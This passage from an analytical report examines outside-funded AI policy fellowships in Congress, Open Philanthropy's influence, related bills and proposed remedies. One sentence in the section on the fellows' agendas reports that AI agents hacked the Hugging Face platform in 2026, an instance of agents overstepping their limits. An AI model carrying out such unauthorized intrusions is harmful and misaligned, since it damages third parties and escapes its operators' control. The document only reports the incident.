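Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction." He compared Open Philanthropy's network with one that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington by funding people in various posts.

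Their argument depends on attention being scarce. A spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Venkatasubramanian replied that analysts could do both, but Congress might not. He thought lawmakers would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so whoever set the agenda for that burst would displace other subjects. Levine pointed out that Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe, but he did not say how their funding compared with that of groups that did.

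#### Who would gain from licensing?

Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench the largest companies because only some companies could cope with it. Levine said that rules aimed at the most advanced models would instead burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems would not need a license.

The two sides had different small companies in mind. As Levine said, a start-up that makes a modest medical chatbot would fall below the threshold and pay nothing. A start-up that wants to train a model to compete with OpenAI's would need a license, as OpenAI would, but would have less revenue to cover the cost. Licensing could help the first company and hurt the second, so its overall effect on competition would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much compliance cost. Neither side gave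 figures.

The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners." Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so if the fellowship had existed to serve its funder's business ties, it should have favored Anthropic's interests over OpenAI's.

The best evidence that someone in the network promoted licensing was an email that a RAND scientist sent in April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. It included a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the proposal off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email, said that the proposal was unfinished, and denied that Open Philanthropy's grants had influenced its recommendations.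 The scientist was not a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal's office had both a fellow and a licensing plan, but Bordelon could not show that the fellow had influenced the plan.

### The debate after October 2023

Other coverage distinguished less carefully between documented ties and suspected motives. Four days after the article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence." Bordelon had attributed the claim of concealment to Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian, and had used the fellows' public biographies in his own reporting. Lazzaro also called the program a way for "Silicon Valley forces" to sway officials from the inside, conflating a foundation's views with the industry's interests.

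Politico used sharper language at the end of December in a long article on effective altruists in Washington, which another site reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration." Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said the money for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favor of those worried about catastrophe.

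The article did not consistently distinguish effective altruists from staffers funded by Open Philanthropy, although taking a grant does not make someone a member of the movement. In one scene, Representative Ted Lieu heard a plea to restrict open-source AI, an effective altruist cause, from someone who worked for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and was not a fellow. Lieu was noncommittal. He said afterward that people who talked about existential threats were sincere, but that very few groups asked him to regulate facial recognition because of bias. His remark supports Raji's complaint about the balance of lobbying, but it does not show that fellows were responsible.

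Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, responded that a focus on catastrophic risks was not "a dismissal of all other research." He said critics had also once called its work on pandemics speculative, but after COVID-19 his organization wished it had done more sooner. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at Graves's foundation and an ally of the movement, said people who accused effective altruists of trying to distract from present harms were "full of it."

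Effective altruists disagreed about the October article in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*. Some commenters thought Bordelon held the movement's defenders to a higher standard than its critics. One complained that he followed Levine's case on licensing with a rebuttal that contained no argument. Another found it "very reasonable" to raise Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties. This commenter believed Open Philanthropy had tried not to use fellows for selfish ends, but did not think people who trusted it less were acting in bad faith. The commenter also guessed, with 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other foundations and companies that court congressional staff, and asked for evidence either way.

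In 2025 criticism came from the conservative Washington Examiner. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on fellows who had worked on controls on advanced chip exports to China, a policy many effective altruists support. The article repeated Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry inserting staffers into Congress, which fits this case poorly because export controls limit what chipmakers can sell. A later Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, extended the criticism to journalism and linked the media fellowship to the government ones.

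Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it took no policy positions, that host organizations determined fellows' work, and that both its fellows and its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. These facts support Horizon's claim about its fellows, but its claim about its donors is harder to check. Open Philanthropy's launch funding is on record, but much of the money Horizon raised later came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to name the original donors.

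## What have the fellows done, and did their funders shape it?

In 2023 critics and defenders argued mostly about what fellows might do, because host offices had revealed little about the fellows' work. Some fellows have since described it, including Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory until 2022. She then advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, as a member of AAAS's Rapid Response Cohort.

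### Documented work

The Consumers LEARN AI Act began as an item on a list of ideas for AI legislation. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, recounted that she drew up the list, Kelly gave feedback and set priorities, and she then developed the ideas with a team. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and run a public campaign in several languages. The campaign would cover what AI can and cannot do, where people encounter it, and how to protect their data and avoid deception.

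Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, and a House version followed in September. Congress passed neither version before the session ended. The bill returned on May 8, 2025, combined with another bill on AI education. Wagstaff had left the Senate by then. In this case, the fellow supplied the idea and the senator decided whether to pursue it.

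Five technology companies had paid about 35 percent of the cohort's costs, and the bill suits them in one respect because, as Wagstaff summarizes it, the government would do the teaching and companies would have no new duties. Bordelon reported in 2023 that some experts feared industry-funded fellows would distract Congress from rules against biased or inaccurate AI, and a critic could count this bill as an example. But Wagstaff does not say that any company suggested the idea. To show why people need AI literacy, she cited lawyers who had relied on court cases that AI invented, an example that does not promote the companies' products.

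A TechCongress fellow who joined Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 worked on an existing bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill dates from 2019, when it stalled in committee, according to *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation*. TechCongress listed algorithmic accountability among the fellow's subjects, along with privacy, labor and disability rights. In 2022 Wyden, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the bill with clearer definitions of the algorithms and companies it covered. They introduced it again in 2023, in a version that applied to generative AI, according to *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Wyden's office.

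The fellow may have helped revise the bill, which would require companies to assess their algorithms and disclose more about them, but could not have originated it. The fellow had once worked for IBM, and that industry background did not keep them from working on regulation.

Some of the programs' own claims are larger and harder to check. TechCongress' *Our impact* credits fellows with helping to draft a House subcommittee's report on technology monopolies and with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Lenhart, a TechCongress fellow on that subcommittee in 2020, more modestly describes the monopoly investigation as the work of committee staff. Many people push for any law that passes, and TechCongress does not separate the fellows' contribution from everyone else's.

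There is less on record about what Horizon's fellows have done in Congress. The Washington Examiner reported that a Horizon profile credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls." That describes the subject of the work but not the fellow's role, which could have been drafting legislation, briefing members or writing background memos. The committee also took TechCongress fellows to work on export controls in 2025 and 2026, so it evidently wanted help with the subject from more than one program.

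### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The most serious allegation about a fellow's influence on a bill also concerns export controls. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act. It would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defense authorization act, but Wagstaff does not list it among the final act's AI provisions.

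The Washington Examiner pointed out that many effective altruists favor limits on chip exports to China. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's business with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office did not respond.

These facts show that the fellow was in the right office at about the right time and that the bill fits a goal common among people close to Horizon's first funder, but not who drafted the bill. The Examiner says the fellow was in the office when staff wrote the letters, but does not say the same about the bill. It also doesn't examine whether Banks wanted tighter controls before the fellow arrived, though it acknowledges that national security hawks support them too. Warren's part in the letters is another reason to doubt that the concern began with one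 fellow in one Republican office.

The way fellows find offices could also explain the overlap. A senator who plans to work on chip exports has reason to want a fellow who understands them, and a fellow who cares about the subject has reason to choose that senator. Fellows often have a choice, since most Horizon fellows get several offers and Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Fellows and host offices would therefore tend to share interests even if no fellow changed a senator's mind. Matching can still matter, because a senator may get more done on a subject with expert help.

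The bill could also have benefited Dustin Moskovitz financially, because it would put American AI companies ahead of foreign buyers for chips, and he had invested in Anthropic. The size of any benefit depends on whether American companies were short of chips, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that they were not.

### Do the fellows share an agenda?

The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic host offices for Horizon, which is good evidence that Horizon does not work for one party. TechCongress aims for an equal split. It placed seven fellows with each party in 2025 and came close to that balance in 2026. Republican offices may also need fellows more. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described a shortage of technical talent "especially on the right" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

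Party balance doesn't rebut the critics' main charge, though, which is that Horizon promotes concern about catastrophic AI risk. That concern exists in both parties, so a funder with that one cause would benefit from having fellows on both sides.

The essays in which some fellows reject apocalyptic views of AI are more relevant, because they would be odd if Horizon required fellows to believe in catastrophic risk. The Examiner also quoted a person close to Horizon who had found a wide range of opinion while socializing with fellows, but this is weaker evidence because the person was anonymous and friendly to the program. Neither the essays nor the quote shows how common skeptics are among the fellows. A program can admit some skeptics and still bring a larger number of people worried about catastrophic risk into Congress than its host offices would otherwise have hired.

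Lawmakers also have reasons to worry about AI that do not depend on fellows. According to Irwin, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In September a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur," in a letter quoted by FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). These events help explain the attention Congress now gives to AI safety, but they came too late to explain Banks's 2025 bill.

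About a month before the Hugging Face attack became public, Representative Nathaniel Moran had already introduced a bill requiring leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He has also co-sponsored three export control bills. He did all this without an AI specialist on his own payroll, which suggests a Republican can take up these causes without a fellow in the office. But the comparison is imperfect, because Moran sits on the House select committee on China, which has its own technology staff and has hosted fellows from both Horizon and TechCongress.

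There appears to be no academic study of whether outside-funded fellows change the legislation their offices produce. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed fellows and other people in policy before recommending Horizon. It found it too early to judge the program's effect on fellows' careers and did not try to measure any effect on bills.

As a rough measure, TechCongress founder Travis Moore said the Senate Judiciary Committee held four hearings on technology in the two years before Facebook's chief executive testified in 2018, and eleven between January and the fall of 2023. He gave these figures in *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a profile by Siegel Family Endowment, which funds TechCongress. Moore also credited technologists on congressional staff with lawmakers' interest in AI guardrails. But the public excitement that followed ChatGPT's release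 in November 2022 would probably have led to more hearings anyway.

### How many fellows stay?

The programs' retention figures look very different, mainly because they count different things.

| Program | What counts as staying | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Horizon, 2026 | A full-time job in policy or government | Over 90% of alumni |
| TechCongress, 2023 | Being able to stay in Congress | Just under a third |
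| TechCongress, end of 2025 | Having become full-time congressional staff | 35 of 130 fellows (27%) |

Horizon's figure, from the recruitment notice that Binghamton University reposted, includes people who moved to federal agencies and probably those who joined think tanks, so it could be accurate even if few of Horizon's congressional fellows stayed in Congress. It also doesn't measure the fellowship's effect, because Horizon looks for applicants who already want a career in public service.

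The TechCongress figures have a narrower scope. The count of 35 comes from TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), and some of those people may have left Congress since. They include five of the 14 fellows (36 percent) in the 2025 class. Four of the five stayed with their host offices, and one moved from Rounds's office to another Republican senator's. The latest class's rate was somewhat higher than TechCongress's overall rate, but one class is too small to show a trend.

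Kevin Kosar told Bordelon that, with this much turnover, fellowships are "not really directly addressing the problem." Congress gets the fellows' help for little money but loses most of their knowledge when they leave.

Moore largely agrees. TechCongress began by sending technologists to Congress for a "tour of duty" and then back to industry, but he came to believe that they do far more once they know the institution. He told Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. At that rate, one person who stays four years does ten times as much as four people who stay a year each. Moore did not say how he measured output, so the figures are best read as an illustration of his view that experience matters a lot.

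In 2023 Moore estimated that Congress needed about 60 technologists on staff to have one present whenever members discussed policy, and he wanted to help it reach that number by 2026. By the end of 2025, only 35 TechCongress alumni had ever joined the permanent staff, so Congress would have needed to hire many technologists from elsewhere to reach 60.

Keeping fellows on would answer Kosar's objection but not the critics who worry about influence. The Washington Examiner argued that Horizon's influence can last because host offices and other parts of government hire its fellows. Once hired, they get their salaries from the government rather than the outside funder, but an outside program still selected and trained them. A critic of that selection would therefore not consider the problem solved.

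### Remedies and their costs

Fuller disclosure would be the easiest remedy. Congress could require Senate forms to name a fellowship program's donors and could adopt the same forms in the House. But offices left required information off about a quarter of the Senate forms that POGO checked in 2016, so someone would need to enforce a new rule. Donors who value their privacy might also give less.

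Some fellows will have to disclose more under the existing rules. In 2027 Horizon will introduce senior fellows, who will earn at least $190,000, according to the notice Binghamton University reposted. Those who work in the Senate will earn well above the current pay threshold for disclosing their finances. Their disclosures will show their investments and other income, but not Horizon's donors.

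Tim Stretton's rule, which would keep fellows away from issues in which their funders have an interest, would prevent the most obvious conflicts. But it would also have stopped Wagstaff from proposing a bill on AI literacy, because AI companies had helped pay for her cohort. Banning only corporate money would be less disruptive. TechCongress and Horizon say they already refuse it, while AAAS's 2023 cohort would have had to replace about a third of its funding. The ban would not cover foundations, so it would not address the complaints against Open Philanthropy.

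Another approach is to train the staff Congress already has. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship on AI policy for mid-career conservative staff, and it co-sponsors a program for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer. This training can reach people who are likely to stay, but outside groups still choose the teachers.

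Representative Moran told Irwin that he is recruiting his own AI fellow to work alongside his legislative staff. His office seems likely to pay the fellow, in which case no outside funder would be involved. Irwin describes the job as a place on Moran's personal staff, and Moran's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a "paid position." But neither description identifies the source of the salary, and "fellow" is also the usual title for someone with outside funding. An office that pays for its own specialist has less money for other staff, and the specialist's knowledge may be lost when the specialist or the member leaves.

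Lenhart wants Congress to rebuild its committee staff, who can spend years on one subject. When Congress created professional committee staff in 1946, it meant to hire them for their expertise, "without regard to political affiliations." Returning to the House's 1992 level would mean adding more than 1,000 people to the 1,170 it had in 2023. Politicians would also have to defend the expense, and few want to, since voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, according to Transformer. Lenhart noted that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, left the idea out of the priorities he sent to colleagues.

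A bipartisan bill introduced in late October 2026 would revive the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks and coordinate with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. Similar bills have failed before, and this one had only about two months to pass before the session ended.

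The bill also sets no budget. Will reported that supporters most recently asked for $6 million. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern version would need closer to $100 million. Congress could instead expand the GAO's technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kosar called that team "better than nothing" but does not consider it a full replacement for the old office.

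A new technology office would give every member a source of advice that Congress controls, but it would not place technologists in members' offices to work on bills day to day, as fellowships do. It could also share some of the fellowships' problems, because the bill would allow the office to use scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. These experts would leave about as quickly as fellows do, and some would return to companies with an interest in the advice they had given.
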